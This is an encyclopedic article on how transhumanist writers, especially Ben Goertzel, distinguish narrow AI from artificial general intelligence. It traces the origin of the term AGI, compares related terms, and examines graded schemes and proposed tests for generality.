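# Narrow AI and artificial general intelligence in transhumanist writing

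## Transhumanism and the words it uses for machine intelligence

Transhumanist writers divide machine intelligence into narrow AI, which carries out specific tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, a chapter in Max More and Natasha Vita-More's anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2013) predicts that humans will build tools that do the work of minds and go beyond "narrow AI" programs. These will include AGIs "capable of coping with unpredictable situations in intelligent and creative ways". A chess program is narrow because it can only play chess unless a programmer rebuilds it, while an AGI could do a job that nobody had prepared it for.

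Goertzel does not say in that sentence how well an AGI must perform, whether it is measured against humans, or whether it must be conscious. Other writers care about those points, and readers often mistake their terms (strong AI, human-level AI, superintelligence) for synonyms of AGI.

### The movement and two of its authors

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, such as lifespan or brain capacity. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay. An organised movement came much later, when a circle of futurists called the Extropians formed around Max More in California in the late 1980s. The idea that machines could outthink humans is older than the Extropians. Heaven (2025) notes in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, published in MIT Technology Review, that Alan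 Turing predicted on the radio in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". A speaker on the podcast The Last Invention therefore goes too far in tracing all of today's talk about AGI and its risks to the Extropians, though they did give people who took the idea seriously somewhere to argue about it.

One of those people was Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher. In August 1997 he wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that the first power to master nanotechnology would probably win world dominion. Grant (1997), in *Re: Goo prophylaxis*, replied by rewriting Bostrom's sentence with nuclear weapons, and then gunpowder, in place of nanotechnology. The next year Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which has used the name Humanity+ since 2008. Bostrom later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University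 of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a far larger audience. Goertzel told MIT Technology Review that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and many others in the industry read it, and that it gave AGI "a stamp of acceptability".

Goertzel, a mathematician and entrepreneur, taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In the late 1990s he started Webmind, a company that tried to train a kind of digital infant on the early internet and soon failed. He has since led OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI, and founded the company SingularityNET. Chace's *Never work with children or animals … or humans* lists SingularityNET alongside Goertzel's position as chair of Humanity+. In the 2013 chapter, Goertzel reports spending about half his time on AGI and the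 other half on narrow AI projects that paid the mortgage.

Goertzel and Bostrom disagree about how worried to be. Goertzel told the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in 2009 that building a benevolent AI of greater than human intelligence should be humanity's top priority. Bostrom's book dwells on how such a project could end in catastrophe. According to Chace, Goertzel thinks a superintelligent machine would most likely be indifferent to people and suspects that Bostrom privately expects extinction, although he grants that Bostrom's words, read literally, are agnostic.

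Goertzel explains transhumanists' interest in AGI by arguing that it would speed up everything else on their list, from genetic engineering to links between brains and computers, because machines that are better at research than people could do the research. He distinguishes the movement from the research field, though. In an interview with Dambrot (2011), *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, he noted that some very solid AGI researchers have no connection with transhumanism, and that plenty of transhumanists think about AGI without doing any research on it. The two overlapped in his own projects. The colleague who ran the Hong Kong laboratory where he was developing OpenCog for video games was also organising a Humanity+ conference with him, and Goertzel hoped the conference would bring in money for the software.

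In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the wish to build AGI to seven connected ideologies, including transhumanism, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Goertzel's account of his conferences supports their argument about social ties, but it does not show that the research depends on the ideology. The quality of the definitions that transhumanists proposed also does not depend on what they hoped for.

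### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the phrase comes from a paper about war. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote it for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, as Gubrud's abstract records. His main worry was the molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products, including copies of itself, out of individual molecules. Two rival countries with assemblers could multiply their arsenals within days, and each would be tempted to strike before the other got ahead. (On the point that Bostrom was disputing that same year, Gubrud took the other side: he thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead.)

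Gubrud (1997) argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that software alone might produce the same danger. People limit how much a country can manufacture and how fast it can fight, because they get tired, make mistakes and go home. Computers had already replaced brains in many lines of work, but nothing could yet replace the human brain in general. He called such a replacement advanced artificial general intelligence, which he defined as "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems must also be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not imitate the brain or be "conscious".

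Most of this definition is easy to check, at least in principle, by putting the machine in charge of the mine and observing how it performs. The part about complexity and speed fits this test less well, since a system might run the mine with much less machinery than a brain contains. Gubrud himself wrote that what matters is whether the system can replace human brains at work. Unlike Goertzel's 2013 sentence, Gubrud's definition sets a standard of performance based on what humans can do.

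Goertzel did not know the paper when he was looking for a book title around 2002. He and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad capabilities, at the human level and beyond, with the working title *Real AI*. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former Webmind employee who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less. Legg had no clear definition in mind. He told MIT Technology Review that he was thinking of "a field of study, rather than an artifact", which may explain why the phrase has worked so badly as the name of a milestone.

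Sources disagree even on the year of the book. Goertzel remembers 2005 and Heaven implies 2007. *Artificial General Intelligence*, Pei Wang's online introduction to the field (Wang, 2007; last updated February 2026), gives 2006. Gubrud's claim surfaced at about the same time. According to Red Hot Cyber, someone said in an online discussion that the term dated from 1997, and the surprised AGI researchers looked up the paper and found that it did. Chace still credits Goertzel with coining the phrase, but Goertzel says "not quite". By his account, Gubrud used it first, Legg came up with it again, and Goertzel used it for a book and then for an annual conference that began in 2008.

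He has doubts about all three words in the name. "Artificial" suggests an artifice or tool, and he hopes to build more than tools. "General" is too strong, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others, so he accepts that generality comes in degrees. "Intelligence" has many definitions, and Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 of them. The name does have the advantages of resembling the familiar "AI" and recalling the "g factor", the general mental ability that psychologists design IQ tests to measure.

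Most AI researchers of the time would have rejected the idea along with the name. In 2002 Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur whom Goertzel cites, estimated that four in five people in the field did not believe in general intelligence and saw only a large collection of separate skills. Of those who did believe in it, four in five thought machines would not have it for a very long time, if ever. Of the remainder, four in five worked on specialised projects anyway because results came faster, and four in five of those still left had, in his view, the wrong theory. That leaves 0.16 percent of the field. Voss was guessing, and Goertzel calls the numbers crude, but the first step matters here because someone who thinks intelligence is only a collection of skills will think narrow and general AI differ only in how many skills they have.

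### Terms that people confuse with AGI

"Strong AI" was the obvious name for Goertzel's project, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using it for machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Kurzweil uses "narrow AI" for the opposite. Goertzel objected that the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", an insulting word for a program like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He also objected that philosophers had already given "strong AI" another meaning.

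That meaning goes back to John Searle, who in 1980 used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Searle rejected this claim. He imagined a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese but has a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. Chinese speakers outside send in questions, and the man follows the rules to write answers that satisfy them, although he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Goertzel paraphrases strong AI as the hypothesis that we should assume a mind wherever a system behaves as if it had one. This is looser than Searle's version, which concerns what a program can produce, not how to judge behaviour.

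Gubrud's mine manager shows how much the two senses differ. If an ordinary digital computer ran the mine, flew the aircraft and planned the battle as well as any human staff, it would be an AGI by Gubrud's definition and strong AI by Kurzweil's. Searle would reply that its performance does not show that it has a mind, and that if it is only running a program, it has none.

Some people still include consciousness in the definition of AGI, including founders of the field. Pennachin and Goertzel, in a description that Globaia quotes, gave their general program its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in Musser's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that many people who say "AGI" today are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. It is better to leave consciousness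 out of the definition, as Gubrud does, because observers can test whether a machine copes with unfamiliar work but have no agreed test for whether it feels anything. A machine could also be conscious without being an AGI, if it felt pain but could do little else.

Human-level AI is the term closest to AGI in everyday use. It means AI that matches a typical human across most tasks or jobs, however it works internally. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," but conceded to Chace that economists and sociologists have good reason to care about it. The standard is also imprecise, since everybody's level of intelligence is slightly different, as Christopher Symons, an AI scientist at the health-care company Lirio, pointed out to MIT Technology Review.

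Whether AGI and human-level AI are the same thing depends on what "general" means. Wang distinguishes several readings. On the most popular one, an AGI can solve every problem that humans can solve, which makes it roughly the same as human-level AI. Critics call this reading anthropocentric. Wang and Goertzel preferred to speak of a potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience". On their reading, a machine that could learn any trade, but took twice as long as a human apprentice and never became quite as good, would be an AGI but not a human-level AI. Conversely, a collection of separate programs, one for each existing job, might match a typical worker at nearly everything, but it would not be an AGI because a programmer would have to extend it whenever a new kind of job appeared.

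Such differences determine whether a claim that AGI has arrived is correct. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, so a superintelligence must be both general and extremely capable. People easily confuse these two requirements. Agüera y Arcas finds that many who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence. Musser separates the two by noting that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks trained mainly to predict text) were general but barely articulate.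 Not everyone accepts the language model example, but the calculator example is uncontroversial. Deep Blue is a more vivid example of a superhuman but narrow system. It beat the best human chess player alive but could not have played a game of draughts, so it was neither an AGI nor a superintelligence.

In the United States, "superintelligence" now has an official meaning unrelated to Bostrom's. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order for federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing law on AI. That law covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans.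 The definition therefore includes Deep Blue as it was in 1997, since it chose its moves in pursuit of an objective set by IBM's engineers. Several agencies still use both terms, sometimes on the same web page, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the old one.

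## What makes an AI system narrow

Deep Blue is the standard example of a narrow system, and the way IBM built it explains why. According to the magazine Distillations, it had a guide to opening moves and a method of rating moves that drew on the knowledge of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Otherwise it relied on speed to work through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on for many moves ahead. It then scored the resulting positions and picked the move that led to the best score, assuming that the opponent also played well.

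Searching ahead like this also works for checkers (draughts). But nearly everything else in Deep Blue was specific to chess, including the opening guide, the scoring of kings and pawns, and the custom chips IBM designed to generate legal chess moves. To make it play checkers, engineers would have had to replace all of that and keep little more than the idea of searching.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the chess computer Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI. They describe the successful AI programs of their day as having "a deliberately programmed competence only in a single, restricted domain", and they liken these programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither learns to do the other's work. A human who watches them can learn to do both.

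They overstate the case when they add that this ability is unique to humans, since many animals pick up some skills by watching others. Their claim that human intelligence is much more widely applicable than that of other species is easier to defend. They leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, because people too are better at some kinds of thinking than at others. The words "deliberately programmed" are also out of date. Engineers now train most narrow systems on data instead of programming their skills by hand, but the systems are just as narrow, in the same way that a beaver that had learned to build dams from its parents would still be unable to build a hive.

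Goertzel (2007), in an article for a journal of the transhumanist Terasem movement, also used Deep Blue as an example of narrow AI. His other example was the driverless car from Sebastian Thrun's Stanford team that won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for autonomous vehicles. He wrote that such programs do one thing very intelligently but do not understand context, whereas an AGI should be able to learn a game by example and work out the rules for itself. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), a reply to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, he applied the term "narrow AI" to most AI research at the time, according to a summary by Proulx (2007).

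The futurist David Wood makes nearly the same distinction in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. Existing systems can plan a route through traffic or recommend molecules for new medicines, he writes, but they can fail when they encounter something that was not in their training, or familiar things in an unusual combination. An AGI would have enough common sense to take such surprises "in its stride". On this account, a narrow system can fail even inside its own domain. This describes a route planner better than it describes Deep Blue, because every chess position, however odd, follows from rules that IBM's engineers knew.

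### Task range and who does the adapting

These descriptions conflate how many tasks a system can do with whether the system or its engineers do the adapting when the task changes. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, combines the two in one glossary entry, which defines narrow AI as AI that is trained for "a specific task or family of tasks" and cannot transfer what it has learned. Bees and beavers don't show the difference, because by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account they are narrow in both ways. But an imaginary animal that was born able to build hives, dams, nests and webs, and could never learn to build anything else, would have a far wider range than a bee and no more ability to adapt.

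Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published monograph, argues that only the adapting matters. Under his definition a system S is narrow if, whenever a change in its circumstances calls for a change in its behaviour, the change comes from "a human acting on S from outside". Range cannot carry the distinction, in his view, because the idea of a single domain stretches too easily. A language model that translates, summarises and writes code does one thing if "language" is one domain, and hundreds of things if it is not. (Kriuk classes most such models as narrow anyway, because he counts writing a prompt as human adaptation.)

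His own definition has the same problem. Deep Blue changed its play whenever Kasparov moved, without an engineer modifying it, yet this obviously should not count as adapting to a new task. To exclude this case, one has to distinguish an ordinary input, such as a chess move, from a change of circumstances, such as a switch to checkers. That means deciding where one task ends and another begins, which he wanted to avoid.

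Kriuk thinks narrowness comes in degrees, and he offers an "adaptivity index" between 0 and 1 to measure them:

α = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that humans must choose for each new task, h_max is the number they would choose for a specialist system tuned by hand, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. A system that needs 5 settings where the specialist needs 50, and performs 95 percent as well, scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Kriuk concedes that developers could game the index by fixing the settings once, during training. A more basic problem is that the index depends on performance through ρ, even though Kriuk insists that capability and narrowness are independent. A system that needed no human settings but did every task half as well as the specialist would score only 0.5.

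A pocket calculator is narrow by both criteria. It does arithmetic, and somebody would have to write a new function for it to convert currencies. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is also narrow by both. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It can do this for proteins its developers never saw, but each new protein is another case of the same task. Engineers would have to build and train a different model to forecast the weather.

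The criteria give different results for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games. Its range is only slightly wider than Deep Blue's, but it does far more of the adapting itself. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, began with the rules of Go and random moves, played against itself, and after each game adjusted its play to what had led to a win. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, according to Mind Matters' *Why AI Chess Champs Are Not Taking Over the World* (2021). AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* describes it as a general algorithm. Kasparov calls it "specialized" because it works in a closed system, according to *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test*. IBM's engineers and Benjamin had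 to put chess strategy into Deep Blue, while DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules and let it find the strategy.

Whether AlphaZero is narrow also depends on whether the name refers to a trained network or to the program that trains it. DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each game. Like Deep Blue, the trained chess network can't play checkers, but the training program could probably learn checkers once an engineer had written in the rules. In 2007, Goertzel wanted an AGI to figure out the rules itself.

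A self-driving car does more kinds of things than AlphaZero, but adapting it to a new setting takes engineers more work than adapting AlphaZero to a new game. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rated a Waymo robotaxi as more general than AlphaGo because driving and navigation involve many tasks. The car also handles many unexpected situations alone, though it may request human help with unusual ones. But if Waymo moved its cars to a country with different traffic laws, its engineers would have to prepare them for the change.

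Neither range nor the ability to adapt is enough for what transhumanists mean by a general system. Kriuk himself describes a program that chooses all its own settings but can solve only one class of equations. It adapts itself, but nobody would call it an AGI. A vast collection of single-purpose programs has range but cannot adapt. This may be why Goertzel wrote in 2007 that progress in narrow AI had contributed so little to AGI, since each new program widened the range of what machines could do but left all the adapting to engineers.

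### Generality and performance

How well a system does a task is separate from how many tasks it can do. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies systems by both in a grid. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, was a co-author. The rows give performance, meaning how a system compares with humans on a given task. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of literate, fluent speakers. The columns give generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level. The general column covers only non-physical tasks. The grid's example systems date from 2023, and language models have improved a great deal since.

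| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where humans do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | none |
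| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none |

"Levels of AGI" gives examples of narrow AI at every level of performance. It places AlphaFold at level 5, the highest, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists, although it does nothing else. Deep Blue is one level lower, which seems fair because it beat Garry Kasparov by only one point in their 1997 chess match.

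Even within a single game, whether an AI system is superhuman can depend on how broadly the task is defined. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, against a human record of 2882, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that it does not understand chess better than all humans in all situations. Stockfish is superhuman at winning games, but not at judging every possible position.

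A calculator beats every human at arithmetic, so on performance alone it belongs at level 5, and Musser called calculators superhuman for that reason. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0 because they do not count it as AI. Level 0 is therefore based on the type of system, unlike the other levels, which are based on performance.

The two dimensions are separate, but a system's place on one affects its place on the other. If generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, raising that level shrinks the range. A system that matched the median professional at a hundred tasks but the top tenth of professionals at only five would be general by the Competent standard and narrow by the Expert one. Morris and colleagues therefore list the language models of 2023 twice, as Emerging AGI overall and as Competent Narrow AI for short essays and simple code.

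The grid's general column also requires that the range of tasks include "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. Classification therefore depends partly on whether the system adapts itself or people adapt it. A machine with a thousand built-in skills and no ability to learn would not fit well in either column.

### Degrees of generality

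Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the grid as a valuable start but object to having only two columns. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone forecasting a system's effects needs to know how narrow or general it is. Their reason is partly practical. A specialised system is unlikely to cause trouble across many sectors at once, while a general one may carry risks from one sector to another. Above a null level, G.0, for systems that cannot do any task, they propose five levels:

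- **G.1, single speciality:** one specific task, such as a single game, with no transfer even to closely related domains. They put AlphaGo here.
- **G.2, task domain mastery:** a closely related set of tasks with a common structure, such as board games. They put the Waymo car here.
- **G.3, multiple task domain mastery:** several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
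- **G.4, majority task domain mastery:** most domains of human cognitive work.
- **G.5, fully general:** every human cognitive task in every domain.

The objection is a fair criticism of the grid but less so of the definition behind it, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range, and a range can be any size. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), other researchers had already added a "Broad" column between narrow and general for systems that reach expert level in some skills and can also handle general tasks. The paper's examples included the medical system Med-Gemini.

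The finer levels distinguish AlphaZero's trained chess network from its training program, while the two-column grid puts both under "narrow". The network belongs at G.1, and the training program, which masters several board games, fits the description of G.2.

The scale has its own faults. "Mastery" describes performance, so a program that played every board game badly would have the range for G.2 but would not fit anywhere on the scale. The description of G.1 includes transfer, which again mixes range with adaptation. The steps are also uneven. Only G.3 lies between playing board games and doing most human cognitive work, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave that rating to both language models they assessed, ChatGPT-3.5 and the later, more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

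### The shifting standard for "real" intelligence

*Strategy Games and AI Intelligence* (Lowry, 2021) describes how chess, now considered a narrow skill, became a criterion for general intelligence in machines. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that skilful chess was generally thought to require "thinking". When programs began to win by examining more moves than any human could, their play came to seem less intellectual. Even chess programmers lost some respect for it. Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later solved checkers, complaining that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science".

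Bostrom and Yudkowsky report that, according to some AI researchers, people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine has it. If these researchers are right, "narrow" may only describe whatever machines can already do.

The complaint is weaker than it looks in the case of chess. People had taken chess as evidence of general intelligence because every good player they knew was a human, who could also cook, argue and learn a trade. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess without those other abilities. Dropping chess as a test corrected a mistaken belief about what chess requires, and anyone could have found how narrow Deep Blue was before the match by asking whether it played checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that even the researchers who make the complaint agree that AI programs lack something important, which they identify as generality.

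The complaint is fair against a critic who names a new task after each success and never says what would be enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". Graded levels help because an improving system can move up a level without anyone having to decide whether it is "really" intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme of Morris and colleagues with this advantage, but also points out that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so whoever revises them can do so as they see fit.

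Morris and colleagues rightly want testers to keep adding new tasks to any AGI benchmark. Engineers can prepare a system for a fixed list of tasks, so passing shows range but not that the system can adapt. The standard can stay the same while the tasks change, as long as the testers decide beforehand how they will choose new tasks and what share a system must pass. Morris and colleagues left that share open. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since individual humans are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

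## Goertzel's definition of artificial general intelligence

In his first book, *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Thirty years later he was still using the phrase, though by then he doubted that the subject needed an exact definition. His definitions of general intelligence don't include a list of tasks or a pass mark.

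### Complex goals in complex environments

The 1993 definition concerns what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it works inside. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that intelligence is "about what, not how", so a brain, a logic program or a neural network could all qualify. They allowed that any sufficiently intelligent system might turn out to need certain internal structures.

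Pennachin and Goertzel compared the definition with an older one from a book on robotics by Winkless and Browning, who defined intelligence as "the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions". They thought the older definition showed why it is wrong to call a chess program intelligent. A chess program only ever encounters arrangements of a few kinds of piece, which are very predictable compared with the world people live in.

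Pennachin and Goertzel found the older definition, appropriate behaviour in unpredictable conditions, vague. People can disagree about what is appropriate, and whether something is unpredictable depends on who is predicting. A creature that could live in ten dimensions might find our world as predictable as we find chess. Goertzel's version replaces appropriate behaviour with achieving goals, which for an animal include food, survival and status. Unpredictable conditions are one thing that makes such goals complex. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that this definition is still subjective, because somebody has to decide which goals and environments are complex.

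Looking back in 2023, Goertzel said that narrow AIs pursue a less complex range of goals and work best in contexts that people or other software have prepared for them. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the successor of OpenCog, quotes him at length. Deep Blue, for example, played in a prepared context. IBM's staff arranged the match, and one of them sat at the board and moved the pieces.

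### From many domains to new ones

A program that forecast the weather perfectly would achieve a complex goal in a complex environment, yet it would do nothing else. The 1993 wording does not clearly exclude it. In 2007 Pennachin and Goertzel therefore added range: general intelligence means acquiring knowledge, applying it and reasoning in a variety of domains. They listed five abilities that an AGI should have if it is to resemble human intelligence roughly:

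- solving general problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a human can;
- most probably, solving problems in some particular domains with special efficiency;
- using its general and specialised abilities together in a unified way;
- learning from its environment, from other intelligent systems and from teachers;
- getting better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them.

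People have specialities too. Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Pennachin and Goertzel concluded that human intelligence is "not all that general". They guessed that any AGI with similarly limited resources would also have a mixture of general and specialised abilities, but admitted that their list might be too anthropomorphic.

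In the Terasem article in which he called Deep Blue narrow, Goertzel (2007) wrote that an AGI should be able to do what a human can: "Go into a new country, learn the language, learn the customs". He added that it should also work out for itself how to represent what it learns. A translation program could supply the language without any of this learning. The customs are harder because the locals may never have put them into words, and a newcomer has to notice which of his own habits cause offence.

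The newcomer, however, already speaks one language and knows that other people have customs. This fits Goertzel's view that AGI lies somewhere between narrow AI and totally general intelligence. By the estimates he cites, a totally general intelligence would need more computing power than the physical universe contains. He called his definition "kind of a fuzzy definition".

Five years later, Wang and Goertzel gave a more demanding definition in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI. They included the ability to "broadly generalize to fundamentally new areas". A traveller in a new country can still draw on experience of other countries. Programming in the 1940s comes closer to a fundamentally new area, because the first programmers had never done anything much like it. Wang and Goertzel did not require an AGI to work in every possible environment, or its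 solutions to be optimal or even always correct.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes Goertzel's 2014 definition of AGI, which has two separate requirements. An AGI must have "a general scope" and must also be good at generalizing across goals and contexts. Most descriptions of narrow AI do not distinguish between the two.

### The core AGI hypothesis

Also in 2014, Goertzel surveyed the field in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and named its unifying belief the "core AGI hypothesis." The hypothesis is that creating and studying systems with broad scope and strong generalization is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. Goertzel (2023) repeated the hypothesis in *Generative AI vs. AGI* and said that AI researchers were far from agreeing on it.

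The main argument for it is that the best way to build one part of a mind in isolation may be very different from the best way to build it inside a complete system. For example, Deep Blue's guide to openings was excellent for starting a game of chess, but it would be useless to a machine that had to learn a new game by watching. Wang and Goertzel added that mainstream AI had split into so many specialities that putting them back together would be difficult, if possible at all. They reported that most AGI researchers thought bundling special-purpose systems would never produce a general one.

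Researchers who became interested in AGI because of the success of deep neural networks often disagree with the hypothesis. According to Goertzel, they tend to expect that improving existing networks step by step will lead to human-level abilities. Goertzel's own position is less strict than the hypothesis suggests. In *The Transhumanist Reader*, he accepted that a path from narrow AI to AGI might be viable, though "certainly not the fastest or easiest way". Two years later, he wrote that the narrow AI work of companies such as Google and IBM was arguably contributing more to AGI than the philosophy at Bostrom's institute.

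Goertzel's definition does not depend on the hypothesis, which is about how to do research. If intelligence is about what a system does, a machine that learned to handle fundamentally new areas would be an AGI even if its engineers had built it by gradually improving a narrow program.

### Unpredictable situations, intelligence and creativity

The sentence in *The Transhumanist Reader* about AGIs that cope with "unpredictable situations in intelligent and creative ways" has three conditions in it.

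"Unpredictable" is close to Winkless and Browning's wording and has the same weakness, since it doesn't specify who is predicting. Goertzel later specified the system's creators. He thinks AI researchers broadly agree that a generally intelligent system should handle situations "quite different from those anticipated by its creators". Kasparov's moves against Deep Blue do not count as such situations, since they were all legal chess moves. An awkward consequence of this standard is that if two teams built identical machines and only one team had thought about floods, a flood would test the generality of only the other team's machine.

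The definition would be circular unless "intelligent" meant something more specific. The 1993 definition suggests it means that the system still achieves its goals. By that standard, a delivery robot that switched itself off whenever anything odd happened would not be acting intelligently, because it would avoid accidents but not deliver the parcel.

Goertzel does not define "creative" in the chapter. Wang and Goertzel come closest to explaining it when they describe an approach to machine creativity by Maricarmen Martinez and colleagues, in which a system generalizes a way of solving problems in one domain and applies it to a new problem in another. On this reading, creativity is a kind of generalization, but it still adds something to the definition. When a car gets stuck in mud, calling for a tow truck is an intelligent but stock response. A driver who pushes the floor mats under the spinning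 wheels has used something made for one purpose to serve another. A machine with a good enough supply of stock responses might cope with many surprises without ever repurposing anything in this way.

### What Goertzel means by a mind

The section of the 2013 chapter titled "What is a Mind that We Might Build One?" mostly explains how to build a mind. The first step is to draw a diagram of the main processes in the human mind and how they interact. The builders then look through existing algorithms and data structures for a set that can do everything in the diagram, and write software that runs them on large networks of computers. This was the plan for OpenCog. Goertzel accepted that researchers who copied the brain in detail might succeed first.

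Elsewhere in the chapter, he follows the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in arguing that the self is a compressed and distorted model that a mind makes of itself. He also thinks that the ordinary feeling of free will is misleading, and that a mind includes loops of interaction with the body and its surroundings. An AGI with a different design might have none of the usual illusions, such as confusing its model of itself with what it really is. A system therefore does not need a humanlike sense of self to be an AGI, although the 2007 description of a program with its own worries and feelings might suggest that it does.

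Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines a mind as a collection of patterns associated with a lasting process that achieves "highly-patterned goals in highly-patterned environments". The quoted phrase is the 1993 definition with "highly-patterned" in place of "complex", because Goertzel takes complexity to mean having a rich variety of patterns.

### The robot student and the human level

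The tests Goertzel has discussed are more concrete than his definitions. According to his 2014 survey, it may be fairly easy to tell when a machine has reached the human level, for example by using the Turing test or seeing whether a robot can graduate from elementary school or university. Measuring partial progress is more controversial.

The robot student is in a similar position to the newcomer in a foreign country, and earning a degree would show that it had managed. It would have to learn from teachers who had not designed it and cope with several years of coursework. The test's weakness is that universities publish their syllabuses, so engineers could prepare a robot for a particular degree. Elementary school might be harder than university, since the robot would also have to use scissors and get along with the other children.

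In 2012, Goertzel and colleagues also discussed a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the test as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Every kitchen is different, so the test involves plenty of surprises, but a robot that could only make coffee might pass. The Turing test, by contrast, is too strict. Pennachin and Goertzel regarded passing it as sufficient but not necessary for general intelligence, because a program without a body may be unable to talk convincingly about having the flu. Similarly, people would fail to imitate a pocket calculator because they would take far too long to answer.

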